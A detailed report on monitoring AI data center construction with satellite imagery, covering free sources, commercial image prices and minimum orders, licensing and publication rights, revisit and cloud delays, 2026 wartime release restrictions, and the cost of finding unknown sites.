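In the webinar, the Center for Progressive Reform said that Google updates its maps every few months, depending on the place, while Sentinel-2 returns every five days. A map update may not include a new image of a particular site, so the image there may be more than a few months old. If the map image of a two-year project such as Stargate Abilene is two years old when the project is finished, it shows the land before construction began.

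*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a June 2026 study, began with 675 facilities from Baxtel, a commercial data center directory. The researchers located each address on a map and looked for a building outline there in OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. They then checked Esri World Imagery to see whether the building could plausibly be a data center.

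The study obtained floor areas for 403 of the 675 facilities, or 60 percent. It lists out-of-date aerial images and the speed of construction among the possible reasons for the gaps, because some new data centers do not yet appear in the available images or maps. It doesn't say how many of the 272 facilities without floor areas were missing for this reason, and other reasons, such as incomplete address data, may matter more. The building outlines came from a release of March 29, 2024, but the study covers data centers operating from May 2024 to April 2025, so the newest buildings were the most likely to be absent.

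The study gives the resolution of Esri's US images as 3 cm. That cannot be right for the whole country, though some small areas may have images that sharp. For checking the outline of a finished hall, the age of the image matters far more than whether its pixels are 3 or 30 cm wide.

The researchers in this study confirmed their existing list of sites with the images but didn't use them to find new ones. An old mosaic would be especially bad for finding new sites, because unlisted sites tend to be the newest.

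### Free aerial photographs

Some governments photograph their whole country from planes and give the images away. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's National Agriculture Imagery Program photographs each state during the growing season every two or three years, at a resolution of about 60 cm or better. At 60 cm, a 5.5 m cooling-tower fan is about nine pixels across, which is enough, by Johnson's figures, to recognize it, but the fan of an air-cooled chiller is less than two pixels across. Switzerland's free national photographs have 10 cm pixels in most of the country, so a chiller fan there would be more than nine pixels across.

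These photographs have known dates and clear licenses, so they are easier to cite than a screenshot of an online map. But the flights are two or three years apart, so they may photograph a two-year construction project only once or miss it completely. For Europe, the Copernicus site also has three mosaics of sharper commercial satellite images, from 2018, 2021 and 2024, that cover nearly the whole continent. These are three years apart, so they can also miss a project or show it only once.

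| Free source | Pixel size | Time between images | Main use at a construction site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days at the equator, 2 to 3 at mid-latitudes | Dating land clearing and roofs |
| Sentinel-1 radar | About 5 by 20 m | 6 days | Detecting new structures through cloud |
| Landsat | 30 m | 8 days with two satellites | Extra dates and the history of the land |
| Online maps | Often under 1 m | Irregular, and the user cannot choose | Identifying equipment, if the image is new enough |
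| US national aerial photographs | About 60 cm or better | 2 to 3 years | A sharp image with a known date |

An analyst can use the coarse images to estimate the date of a sharp one. Suppose an undated screenshot of an online map shows three halls with roofs and a fourth without. If Sentinel-2 shows that the third roof went on in March and the fourth in June, the map image was taken between those months. The analyst can then count the generators in the screenshot and give the count an approximate date. If the map image predates construction, the analyst can still use free sources to date the halls, but not to identify the machines beside them.

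## Buying commercial images: price, minimum order and license

An analyst who needs a recent image sharp enough to show cooling equipment usually has to buy one. Sellers charge roughly $19 to $33 per square kilometer for images at 30 cm resolution. They also set a minimum order area, which can be many times larger than the site. The buyer gets only a license, which limits how the image can be shared and published.

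### Who owns the satellites and who sells the images

The Federation of American Scientists names Vantor, Airbus and Planet as the commonly used commercial suppliers. Vantor, an American company formerly called Maxar, operates the WorldView satellites, the best of which record 30 cm images. Airbus has the Pléiades Neo satellites, also at 30 cm, and the older Pléiades pair at 50 cm. Planet has the SkySat satellites at 50 cm and the PlanetScope fleet, with pixels of 3 to 5 m.

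Other countries' satellites can be cheaper. *Apollo Mapping*, a guide from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, lists Korean and Chinese satellites in the same catalog as American and European ones. It gives typical prices of $6 per square kilometer for 70 cm images from China's Jilin-1 and $17.50 for images from Vantor's WorldView-2. The guide lists WorldView-2's resolution as 25 cm, but other sellers list its images at 50 cm.

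Satellite owners sell directly to large customers. SkyWatch's *Evaluating Satellite Imagery Providers* (2026) warns that these contracts often come with a high annual minimum. SkyWatch is a reseller and benefits if buyers believe this, but it also says that resellers take a cut, which can make a single image slightly more expensive. Older resellers offer single images for a few hundred dollars, so SkyFi's *One platform for geospatial data* exaggerates, at least for single images, when it describes an industry built on "six-month sales cycles and seven-figure minimums".

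On SkyWatch and SkyFi, the customer draws an area on a map, sees the price and pays. Apollo Mapping prices each order individually because, as its *How To Order Commercial High-Resolution And Medium-Resolution Satellite Imagery* explains, every satellite company has its own price structure. The customer picks an image from low-resolution previews, or emails the coordinates, and waits for a quote. The previews show whether an image is cloudy, but not whether a chiller's fans will be distinct at full resolution.

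Epoch AI has used all three resellers. Apollo Mapping delivered the Airbus images for its launch in 2025, SkyFi delivered aerial photographs from Vexcel, and most of Epoch AI's orders now go through SkyWatch.

Buying can still be slow. In Geoawesome's *Welcome to the Satellite Hunger Games!*, a buyer with about twenty years in the industry describes spending two months and visiting more than 15 websites to license one image and an elevation model of a remote heritage site. Several sales departments never replied, and no supplier would provide a sample of the exact location beforehand. The project didn't use the data because it was unsuitable.

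### What the sellers charge

The table shows 2026 prices from three sellers. The SkyFi rows come from SkyFi's *Market-Low Transparent Pricing for Commercial Satellite Imaging* as of April, and the SkyWatch rows come from SkyWatch's *Transparent pricing, before you ever talk to sales* as of late November. LandInfo (2026), a reseller of maps and images, published its price list for North American customers in January. The last two columns show the least a buyer can spend on one image, calculated as the price times the minimum order.

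| Seller | Image | Archive, per km² | Tasking, per km² | Minimum order, archive / tasking | Cheapest archive order | Cheapest tasking order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyFi, April | 1 m | $4 | $7 | 5 / 25 km² | $20 | $175 |
| | 50 cm | $7 | $12 | 5 / 25 km² | $35 | $300 |
| | 30 cm | $22.50 | $30 | 5 / 25 km² | $112.50 | $750 |
| SkyWatch, November (starting prices) | 1–8 m | $2.50 | $3.50 | 1 / 25 km² | $2.50 | $87.50 |
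| | 50–99 cm | $10 | $12 | 1 / 25 km² | $10 | $300 |
| | 30–49 cm | $19 | $29 | 1 / 1 km² | $19 | $29 |
| LandInfo, January | Vantor 50 cm | $15 | $25 | 25 / 25 km² | $375 | $625 |
| | Vantor 30 cm | $25.50 | $32.50 | 25 / 25 km² | $637.50 | $812.50 |
| | Airbus 50 cm | $12.50 | $21.25 | 25 / 100 km² | $312.50 | $2,125 |
| | Airbus 30 cm | $22.50 | $32.50 | 25 / 100 km² | $562.50 | $3,250 |

The three sellers charge nearly the same price per square kilometer for a new 30 cm image, but the cheapest order ranges from $29 to $3,250, almost entirely because their minimum orders differ.

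SkyFi's lowest advertised prices differ between its pages. In May 2026, SkyFi's *How does your pricing work?* listed $20 for an archive image and $175 for a new one, which matches the April prices for 1 m images. In August, SkyFi's front page, *Earth Intelligence Platform*, advertised $15 and $200. The $200 may be left over from SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025), the August 2025 list, in which a new 1 m image cost $8 per square kilometer with a minimum order of 25 square kilometers. The $15 matches neither the April prices nor the August 2025 list. SkyFi calculates the exact price before the customer orders, so that figure is safer to budget from than the advertised prices.

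On SkyWatch's list, a new 30 cm image starts at $29, while a new image at 50 cm or coarser costs at least $87.50 because the minimum order is 25 square kilometers. The 30 cm image would be cheaper than a new 50 cm image at $300 for any site smaller than about 10 square kilometers. But each row of the list combines several satellites, and the lowest price and the lowest minimum may not belong to the same one. A buyer should check the total for the particular satellite before planning a year's work around $29 images.

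The minimum order for Vantor's archive is similarly uncertain. *SkyFi adds Vantor data to expand access to high resolution earth imagery* (Oxford, 2026) reported in January that SkyFi customers could order as little as 1 square kilometer from it. The Journal of Space Commerce's *SkyFi Integrates Vantor to Deliver On-Demand High-Resolution Geospatial Imagery* gives the same figure, but both articles closely follow one company announcement. In June, SkyFi's *Coming Soon* still listed Vantor's archive as unavailable. By August, SkyFi's front page offered Vantor images on demand but did not give their minimum order.

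The 1 square kilometer minimum is plausible, since SkyWatch sells Vantor's images and has the same minimum for archive images of this sharpness. But the minimum depends on the seller. LandInfo's is 25 square kilometers, so at its price of $25.50 per square kilometer, an image of a 2 square kilometer site would cost $637.50, compared with $51 if the buyer could order only the site.

Aerial photographs can be better value than satellite images. In SkyFi's 2025 price list, aerial photographs with a resolution of 11 to 15 cm cost $35 per square kilometer, with a minimum order of 1 square kilometer. A photograph of the same 2-square-kilometer site would cost $70, less than SkyFi's cheapest 30 cm satellite image, and would be sharp enough to count chiller fans reliably. SkyWatch's prices start at $50 per square kilometer, with a minimum order of 0.1 square kilometers. Both companies sell only existing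 photographs, so the buyer is limited to dates when a plane has already flown over the site.

Radar images are more expensive. On SkyFi's 2025 list, archive images from the radar company ICEYE cost $450 each and new ones start at $1,050. An analyst would normally buy a radar image only if cloud had hidden a site at an important moment and the free Sentinel-1 images were too coarse.

### Why other estimates are higher

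The Federation of American Scientists puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and hundreds to several thousand dollars per image. It calls recent high-resolution images "often prohibitively expensive". The Federation's figures fit the traditional resellers well, though they seem hard to reconcile with SkyFi's $112.50. Among those resellers, LandInfo charges $15 per square kilometer for Vantor's 50 cm archive, and its cheapest orders for the images in the table run from $312.50 to $3,250. Apollo Mapping's prices start at $300 to $800 for its usual minimum order of 25 square kilometers.

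Surcharges explain part of the upper end of the price range. For a new 30 cm Vantor image, LandInfo adds 80 percent in some high-demand regions, which raises the price from $32.50 to $58.50 per square kilometer. Limiting cloud cover to 5 percent instead of 15 adds $20 per square kilometer. Limiting the satellite's tilt to 15 degrees instead of 20 adds another $2, which is worth paying if the analyst wants to count fans. With all three surcharges, the price is $80.50 per square kilometer, or about $2,000 for the minimum order.

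More unusual orders can cost several hundred dollars per square kilometer. On SkyFi's 2025 list, a set of three new 30 cm images from different angles, useful for measuring heights, costs $90 per square kilometer, with a priority surcharge of $270. Few people tracking data centers need this kind of order. However, an ordinary image can cost as much per square kilometer if the buyer divides the price by only the area they wanted to see.

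### What it costs to watch one site, or 96

At SkyFi's April prices, a tasked 30 cm image covers at least 25 square kilometers and costs $750, or $30 per square kilometer. A site of 2 square kilometers takes up 8 percent of that area, so the buyer pays $375 per useful square kilometer, more than twelve times the list price. For Stargate Abilene, at 3.5 square kilometers, the buyer pays $214. Archive images have a smaller minimum order, which lowers the price per useful square kilometer to $56 for the smaller site and $32 for Abilene.

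The extra land is sometimes useful. A minimum order of 25 square kilometers is a square with 5 km sides, which may include a neighboring data center if several companies have built in the same business park. But under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a single campus can spread over almost 10 km, which would require a larger order or a second one.

The cost rises quickly for anyone who follows many sites. Suppose an organization wanted a new 30 cm image every quarter of each of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covered in November 2026:

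96 sites × 4 images × $750 = $288,000 a year

The same 384 images would cost very different amounts elsewhere:

- $55,680 at SkyWatch's starting price, with 5 square kilometers for each site
- $115,200 at SkyFi, for 50 cm images instead of 30 cm
- $312,000 at LandInfo, for Vantor's 30 cm images
- $1,248,000 at LandInfo, for Airbus's 30 cm images

These totals leave out surcharges and volume discounts. They also assume a new image of every site each quarter, which is more than most sites need. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists five high-resolution images, about one a year, of a site where land clearing began in November 2021. The latest is from May 2026. Five archive images at SkyFi's minimum would cost $562.50, and five tasked images $3,750.

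A cheaper plan would spend most of the money on sites where construction is active. Of the 96 sites, 20 had nothing running yet. Tasking a 30 cm image of each of those every quarter would cost $60,000 a year, and buying one archive image a year of each of the other 76 would add $8,550. The total of $68,550 is less than a quarter of the original budget. It is probably a little too low, because some running sites are still adding buildings and some rural ones may have no suitable archive image. According to Apollo Mapping, the images that satellite companies take without a customer's order are mostly of cities, suburbs and coastlines.

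An analyst can reduce the bill further by waiting until free Sentinel-2 images show a finished roof, because the first paid image is then more likely to show cooling equipment than bare steel. On this evidence, the Federation's phrase "prohibitively expensive" is fair for frequent tasking of a long list of sites, but too strong for a journalist or campaigner who needs one or two images of a single site.

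### Subscriptions

Customers who need images regularly can pay for a subscription instead. One kind lets them order new images covering up to a set area each year. Another gives access to a stream of frequently updated images, such as PlanetScope's. These images can help show when a roof was built, but counting cooling fans would still require buying sharper images separately.

Subscriptions can lower both the price and the minimum order. LandInfo halves Airbus's minimum for new images, from 100 to 50 square kilometers, for customers who subscribe to five or more. A 30 cm image then costs $1,625 instead of $3,250, before any further discount. That is still more than twice SkyFi's $750, so subscribing may not be the cheapest way to watch small sites. Universities may do better with LandInfo's education discounts of 30 percent on Vantor images and 50 percent on Airbus images.

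An allowance suits an organization that knows roughly how many images it will need. At $750 an image, a $50,000 subscription would have to replace at least 67 single orders to pay for itself. Buyers should also check whether they keep their images after the subscription ends, because SkyWatch says some customers lose access once they stop paying. That would be a serious problem for anyone who needs old images as evidence of when a data center was built.

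### Who may see the image

Buyers of commercial satellite images don't own them, according to the *Usage Guidelines* of the University of Minnesota's Polar Geospatial Center. Upstream Tech's *Imagery use & sharing FAQ*, written for customers of its monitoring software, says the satellite owner's restrictions still apply to images bought through a reseller.

The standard license is usually for internal use. SkyFi's *End User License Agreement (EULA)* lets the buyer put the image on as many of its own computers as it needs. The buyer may also give the image to contractors working on its behalf, if they accept the same limits in writing and return the image afterward, but may not pass the file to any other organization. A newspaper could therefore hire an outside analyst to interpret an image, but could not send the file to a partner newspaper without further permission.

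Joint projects often need a more expensive license. European Space Imaging's *Vantor (formerly Maxar) Licensing* (2025) sets the surcharge for sharing a Vantor image at 20 percent for a group of up to five users and 45 percent for a larger one. A "user" here is a licensed customer, such as a whole company, and the license covers all of that customer's employees. On a $750 order, the surcharge would be $150 or $337.50.

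Under European Space Imaging's *Internal Use License Summary*, using an image on behalf of another company is a commercial purpose, which the license forbids. A consultant or research firm that buys an image to answer a client's question should therefore ask whether the client must be the licensed user.

### Whether it may be published

The right to view an image does not include the right to publish it. SkyFi lets buyers post an extract on a website or distribute it in print, but only for promotion, and website visitors must not be able to download it. It is unclear whether a news story or a research report counts as promotion, so a buyer who plans to publish should get written permission first.

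Vantor's internal license also allows limited display online. The company's older terms, Maxar's *End User License Terms*, cap the displayed extract at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. At 30 cm resolution, that covers a square about 614 m on each side, roughly a ninth of the area of Stargate Abilene. It could show one hall and its chillers in full detail, but not the whole campus.

Wider publication requires an additional license. Maxar's *Display and Media License* (2021) covers newspapers, reports, books, websites, social media and television. The publisher has to credit Maxar and may reveal only the time of capture, the satellite and the combination of color bands. Online, the image must not be downloadable or contain the location data that software uses to place it on a map. European Space Imaging still sold display rights as an extra in November 2025, so publishers should ask for them when requesting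 a quote.

Each satellite owner has its own rules and form of credit. SkyWatch tells customers to find the satellite and year in the file that comes with the image, and recommends contacting its support team before using an image in the media. Geoawesome reports that some suppliers forbid customers from publishing comparisons of their images with a competitor's, which would prevent an analyst from showing readers whose images are best for counting fans.

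### Why measurements are easier to share than pictures

Most of these limits do not apply to facts an analyst takes from an image. SkyFi's license lets the buyer distribute a "derivative work", which it defines as a product that contains no image data and cannot be used to reconstruct the image. Airbus uses nearly the same definition in a research license, and Maxar lets customers use "data derivatives" for any purpose.

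A table that lists the number of chillers, the fans on each and the date of the image would meet SkyFi's definition. But SkyFi treats the same image with colored outlines drawn around the chillers as a modified image, because it still contains the original picture, and restricts it in much the same way as the original. Some suppliers are stricter about measurements, and SkyWatch warns that some licenses forbid the resale of information drawn from an image. An investor or data company should check for this clause before selling any figures taken from an image.

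The data in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) is under a Creative Commons Attribution license, so anyone may copy, redistribute and reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. The license covers Epoch AI's construction dates and its estimates of power, computing capacity and cost. It can't cover the commercial images beside them, because the rights to those belong to Airbus, Vantor or Vexcel.

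A newspaper can therefore print Epoch AI's figure for Stargate Abilene's power without permission, but it would need Airbus's permission or its own license to print the Airbus photograph next to it. If a coarser picture is enough, the newspaper can use a free Sentinel-2 image, which requires neither.

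## How old the picture is: revisit, cloud and delivery

A sharp image that a customer pays for can still be months old. An image's age is the time between when the satellite takes it and when someone uses it, while the customer's wait is the time between ordering the image and receiving it. If an analyst buys an archive image on March 1 and receives it the next day, the wait is one day, but an image taken on November 10 is almost four months old when it arrives. If the analyst instead orders a new image on March 1, the satellite takes it on March 16 and the file arrives on March 17, the wait is 16 days and the image is one day old when it arrives.

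### The parts of the delay

Several things have to happen before an analyst can use a new image:

- A satellite has to pass close enough to see the site.
- The sky over the site has to be clear at that moment.
- The supplier has to give the order a place in the queue, because a satellite can point at only one place at a time and other customers may want the same pass.
- The supplier has to download, process and deliver the image.
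- The analyst has to study it and check it against permits or earlier images.

Waiting for a satellite pass, clear skies or a turn in the queue delays when the image is taken, so the customer waits longer. Delivery and analysis happen after the image is taken, so they add to the wait and also make the image older.

An archive image has already been taken, so the buyer waits only for delivery. SkyFi says most existing images are ready to download within 24 hours of purchase, and SkyWatch says getting an archive image should be instant.

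Tasking takes much longer. SkyWatch estimates "days or weeks", and New Space Economy's *SkyFi* (2026), a profile of the company, warns that new images can take significantly longer than 24 hours. SkyWatch doesn't give separate estimates for standard and priority orders, although it notes that customers with a direct contract often get higher priority than those who buy through a third party. Paying a priority surcharge can move an order up the queue, but it doesn't affect when the satellite next passes over or whether the sky is clear. Priority should therefore help most in dry regions where many customers compete for images, and least at a cloudy rural site with no competing orders.

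Delivery is usually the shortest part of the delay. SkyWatch advises buyers who need images for disaster response to look for suppliers that deliver within hours of capture. Planet's customers can normally get its images almost immediately, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The analyst's schedule can add more delay than delivery does. A firm that checks every site once a month, as Cleanview does, sees a new image about 15 days after it becomes available, on average. Weekly checks, like SynMax's, reduce that to three or four days.

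### Why a daily revisit may not produce a recent image

A supplier that advertises daily revisits is promising only a daily chance to take an image. The sharpest satellites photograph narrow areas and mostly point where customers have asked them to. If nobody orders an image of a site, a satellite can pass within range every day for a year without photographing it. This is especially likely for rural data centers, since suppliers seldom take sharp images of rural land without an order. Planet's PlanetScope fleet photographs land routinely, but its images are too coarse to show cooling equipment.

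Some of the advertised chances to image a site are also unlikely to produce a useful picture. SkyWatch gives the example of a satellite that passes every day at 2 p.m. over a region that is usually cloudy at that hour. On some days, a satellite may have to tilt steeply to see the site, which makes the image coarser. If only one daily pass in three is close enough to overhead for counting chiller fans, the effective revisit time for that purpose is three days.

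The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates shows how irregular the results can be. The Federation of American Scientists followed its construction with six sharp Airbus images from Google Earth:

| Date of sharp image | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | |
| November 16, 2024 | 197 |
| April 3, 2025 | 138 |
| May 28, 2025 | 55 |
| June 10, 2025 | 13 |
| August 22, 2025 | 73 |

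The gaps are in this free source, and Airbus may have more images of Ajman in its own archive. But the Federation also says that suppliers make older images more readily available than new ones, which helps someone reconstructing a site's history more than someone who wants to know what is there today.

### Waiting for a clear sky

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much cloud adds to the wait. Suppose a satellite passes every T days, and each pass has the same probability p of a clear view, whatever the weather was on the last pass. Then:

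average wait = T / p

chance of no clear view in n passes = (1 − p)^n

Sentinel-2 revisits the equator every five days, so T is 5. If 40 percent of passes are clear, a clear view takes 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 passes on average, or 12.5 days. The chance that all six passes in 30 days are cloudy is 0.6^6, or about 5 percent. The table shows how quickly the wait grows in cloudier places.

| Chance that a pass is clear | Average wait | Chance of no clear view in 30 days | Time needed for a 95% chance of a clear view |
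|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.3 days | 0.4% | 20 days |
| 0.4 | 12.5 days | 5% | 30 days |
| 0.2 | 25 days | 26% | 70 days |

The formula for the average wait assumes the analyst starts waiting just after a pass. For an analyst who starts at a random moment, the average wait is half an interval shorter, or 10 days instead of 12.5.

Otherwise, the model is too optimistic, mainly because cloudy days come in runs. Suppose 20 percent of passes are clear over the long run, but a cloudy pass is followed by another cloudy pass 90 percent of the time, instead of the 80 percent the simple model assumes. The chance of no clear view in 30 days then rises from 26 percent to 47 percent (0.8 × 0.9^5), and the average wait rises from 25 days to 45.

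Seasons cause a similar error. If 60 percent of passes are clear in the dry half of the year and 20 percent in the wet half, the yearly average is 40 percent, which would give a 5 percent chance of going 30 days without a clear view. The actual chance is below 1 percent in the dry half and 26 percent in the wet half. An analyst should therefore use the value of p for the relevant month.

Persistent cloud also makes additional satellites less useful than they seem. SkyWatch notes that if one supplier doesn't have a clear view, a reseller can check whether another does. But two satellites that pass within an hour of each other will probably be blocked by the same clouds. A satellite that passes at a different time of day, or two days later, is more likely to help.

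For tasked images, p also depends on how much cloud the order allows. A stricter limit lowers the chance that cloud hides the chillers, but fewer passes meet the limit, so the wait is longer.

Radar works through cloud, so p becomes 1 and the average wait for Sentinel-1 is its six-day revisit time. That is much shorter than 25 days, but it applies only to changes that radar can show, such as the arrival of a steel frame. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) gives the example of Conflict Ecology, a research group at Oregon State University, which used Sentinel-1 images to estimate earthquake damage to buildings in Venezuela.

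### Dating an event between two images

Satellite images date an event to the period between the last clear image without it and the first clear image with it. That period can be long even when the newest image is recent. If one image is from yesterday and the one before it is from six months ago, a change that appears between them could have happened at any time in those six months.

If clear images come every G days, the best single estimate of an event's date is usually the midpoint between the last image without it and the first image that shows it. This estimate can be wrong by up to G/2 days, and is wrong by G/4 on average if the event was equally likely on any day. The date of the first image that shows the event is a worse estimate because it is late by G/2 days on average and by as much as G. For something that appeared at Ajman during the 138-day gap, the midpoint would be wrong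 by about 35 days on average, and the date of the later image by 69.

These errors become more serious when a site keeps growing. Suppose a company adds a 100 MW hall to a campus every three months. The roofs go on in the middle of months 3, 6, 9 and so on, so eight halls have roofs by the end of month 25. If an analyst estimates the campus's capacity on that day by counting roofs, the result will depend on the age of the newest image.

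| Age of the newest image | Roofed halls in the image | Estimated capacity | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 800 MW | None |
| 3 months | 7 | 700 MW | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 6 | 600 MW | 25% |
| 12 months | 4 | 400 MW | 50% |

The percentage error is even larger early in the project. At the end of month 7, two halls have roofs, but a six-month-old image shows none.

The dates are also misleading. If the analyst gets an image every six months, at the end of months 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, each image after the first shows two new halls. Dating the halls by these images would make the first one 4.5 months late and the second 1.5 months late. The company would also seem to finish two halls at once and then do nothing for six months, when it was building at a steady pace. An investor could mistake these gaps for delays.

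A clear image from the middle of a window halves it, so it makes sense to search the widest windows first. Free Sentinel-2 images can often narrow the window for a roof to days or weeks. At Ajman, the last sharp image in the Federation's series is from August 22, 2025, and a Sentinel-2 image from November 13 shows substantial progress on the roof. Sentinel-2 had about 16 chances to photograph the site between those dates, one every five days, so an analyst could probably date the roof much more precisely.

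Chillers and generators are harder to date because you need sharp images from both before and after they were installed. The roof date can help, since the Federation's usual order of construction puts cooling equipment after roofing. If the last sharp image is from January, the roof went on in April and the next sharp image shows chillers in August, the chillers probably arrived between April and August. The April limit is approximate because builders sometimes work on several parts of a site at once.

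### Restrictions on release

Governments and suppliers can also delay or withhold an image after a satellite has taken it. In 2026, the war between the United States, Israel and Iran led to restrictions on imagery across a region where companies are building large AI data centers.

Soon after the Iran war began on February 28, Planet imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf States and nearby conflict zones, but not of Iran. On March 10, it extended the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). The longer delay also covered all of Iran and nearby allied bases (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but made the decision itself.

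In April, the US government asked satellite image suppliers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely. Planet agreed and applied the policy to images taken since March 9, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. The company offered to release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but it was already applying its own controls to parts of the Middle East. These controls can limit who orders new images, or buys old ones, of places where American and allied forces are operating or that their adversaries are targeting.

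The restrictions have since partly eased. In early July, Planet reopened access to images of nearly 800 sites in Iran while keeping limits on most of the Middle East, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). On October 6, the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks. But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), citing the New York Times, described restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The House Intelligence Committee has also asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts, so tighter controls are possible.

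Apollo Mapping says the zones had included some places in Europe and North America. It does not name the places, so it is unclear whether any contained a large AI site.

The US government also asked the European Union to delay free Copernicus images, and on July 13 the EU agreed to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf*. Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* reports that the delay covers only shipping routes in the Gulf of Oman to and from the Strait of Hormuz. A one-day delay there makes almost no difference to anyone tracking a construction project. The precedent matters more because it shows that even an open-data program can restrict its images for security reasons, though Internazionale describes it as an isolated case so far.

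For data centers, the most relevant restrictions are those on sharp images of the Gulf States, which include the United Arab Emirates. Press coverage has focused on military bases and war damage, and it does not show that a supplier refused to sell an image of a particular data center. But Planet's March delays applied to all new images of the Gulf States, including those of Khazna's data center in Ajman. The roof there was well advanced in November 2025, and Khazna expected to complete the initial phase in December 2026, so the restrictions came when an analyst would most want sharp images of newly installed cooling equipment.

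A two-week delivery delay makes each image two weeks older when it arrives but does not lengthen the time between images. If a supplier withholds images indefinitely, the record has a gap until the supplier releases them. Limits on tasking can leave a permanent gap, because the images were never taken.

Analysts have some alternatives. Antena 3 reports that European satellite companies were attracting new customers by May, including energy traders and media organizations that had lost access to American images. Chinese satellites can also photograph the region.

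## Finding unknown sites and confirming known ones

Satellite images are most useful to someone who already knows where to look. Outsiders learned the locations of most of the AI data centers they follow from news stories, companies or public records, then confirmed them with images. Searching a whole region for unreported sites costs far more and produces many false alarms. A government could still afford to search for the largest sites, which helps explain why researchers who study AI treaties are more optimistic about satellites than analysts who work with public images.

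### From a lead to a purchased image

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news outlets, other organizations' databases, social media posts and its own earlier list of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI processors. Stargate Abilene was already on that list. The data firm Aterio reported another site, the Goodnight data center of the developer Crusoe. From there, the search usually goes like this:

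1. The lead gives a company and a rough location, such as a city or county.
2. An analyst looks over the area in Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images. Google Earth is sharper, but Sentinel-2 is more likely to show land cleared in the past few months.
3. The analyst compares any large buildings with designs that the same company has used elsewhere.
4. If nothing turns up, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents, which often contain a more exact address. A permit application may also name the owner and include blueprints.
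5. Once the location is certain, the analyst buys a sharp archive image or tasks a satellite, mainly to see the cooling equipment.

When the free images fail, then, Epoch AI goes back to documents instead of buying sharper images of the whole area.

The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch's researchers saw a big patch of freshly cleared land in a Google Earth image of a large part of the county, and zoomed in to find buildings that could be data centers. Sharp aerial photographs then confirmed that the buildings matched those at Amazon's site in Indiana.

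The cleared land made this site easy to spot, but without the newspaper story, it could just as well have been for a warehouse or a housing development. Epoch AI would also have had no reason to examine this county before the roughly 3,000 others in the United States.

One site can also lead to others. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about while looking through a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center. Images revealed these two sites only because a lead had already brought the researchers to the park. Companies often build near one another because they want the same power lines and industrial zoning, so the area around a known site is a much better place to search than random countryside.

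Prometheus would be hard to recognize by looking for a standard data center design. According to 404 Media, it combines ordinary Meta buildings with weatherproof tents and space in shared data centers. Epoch AI estimated its capacity from land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment.

An individual can follow the same steps on a small budget. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, a set of unsigned project notes from May 2025, describes an attempt to find Stargate Abilene. The search started from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which included photos of the site and named the town. Google Earth images from 2021 and 2023 showed little development. The author then paid $200 for a commercial image taken on April 12, 2025. It arrived an hour and a half later, and the author confirmed the location by matching a cross shape on the ground with one in a video.

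According to the notes, satellite images are better for confirming clues from other sources than for finding new ones, partly because Google Earth's images were a year or more out of date. The minimum order of 25 square kilometers also made it expensive to experiment, though some sellers now accept much smaller orders.

The documents can also appear long before construction, when a satellite image of the site may show only a field. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a list of planned American sites. Developers keep many of these sites secret for as long as they can by using holding companies. Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC.

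Even when work has begun, an image may not show what the work is for. A sharp image of the Ajman site from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Khazna announced the project more than five months later, so an analyst searching the United Arab Emirates that spring could have seen the yards but could not have known they were for a data center. After the announcement, the image became useful evidence of when work began.

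### The cost of searching everywhere

Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometers. At SkyFi's April 2026 price of $22.50 per square kilometer, 30 cm archive images of the whole county would cost $42,750. An aerial photograph of a 3-square-kilometer site would cost $105 at SkyFi's 2025 price. The lead and the free images cut the cost of the search by a factor of about 400.

The table extends this calculation to larger areas. It also estimates how long one person would need to look at every image, assuming 10 seconds per square kilometer, about the area that fits on a large screen in full detail.

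| Area searched | Size | 30 cm images at $22.50 per km² | 50 cm images at $7 per km² | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison County, Mississippi | 1,900 km² | $42,750 | $13,300 | 5 hours |
| Hebei province, China | 188,000 km² | $4.2 million | $1.3 million | 520 hours |
| Inner Mongolia, China | 1.18 million km² | $27 million | $8.3 million | 3,300 hours |
| All land except Antarctica | 135 million km² | $3.0 billion | $945 million | 375,000 hours |

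These figures are for a single search, which the buyer would have to repeat to catch new construction. Searching every quarter would cost four times as much per year. The figures are also based on the assumption that the archive has a recent image of every square kilometer, which is unlikely in rural areas. A very large customer could presumably negotiate a discount, so the totals are only a rough guide.

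A two-stage search is cheaper. The analyst first uses free Sentinel-2 images to mark cleared land and large new buildings, then buys sharp images of only those places. If Madison County had 30 such places, the images would cost 30 × $112.50 = $3,375, about 8 percent of the price of full coverage. However, the analyst gets no sharp images of sites missed in the first stage. This matters most for older buildings that a company has converted, because there may be no cleared land to notice.

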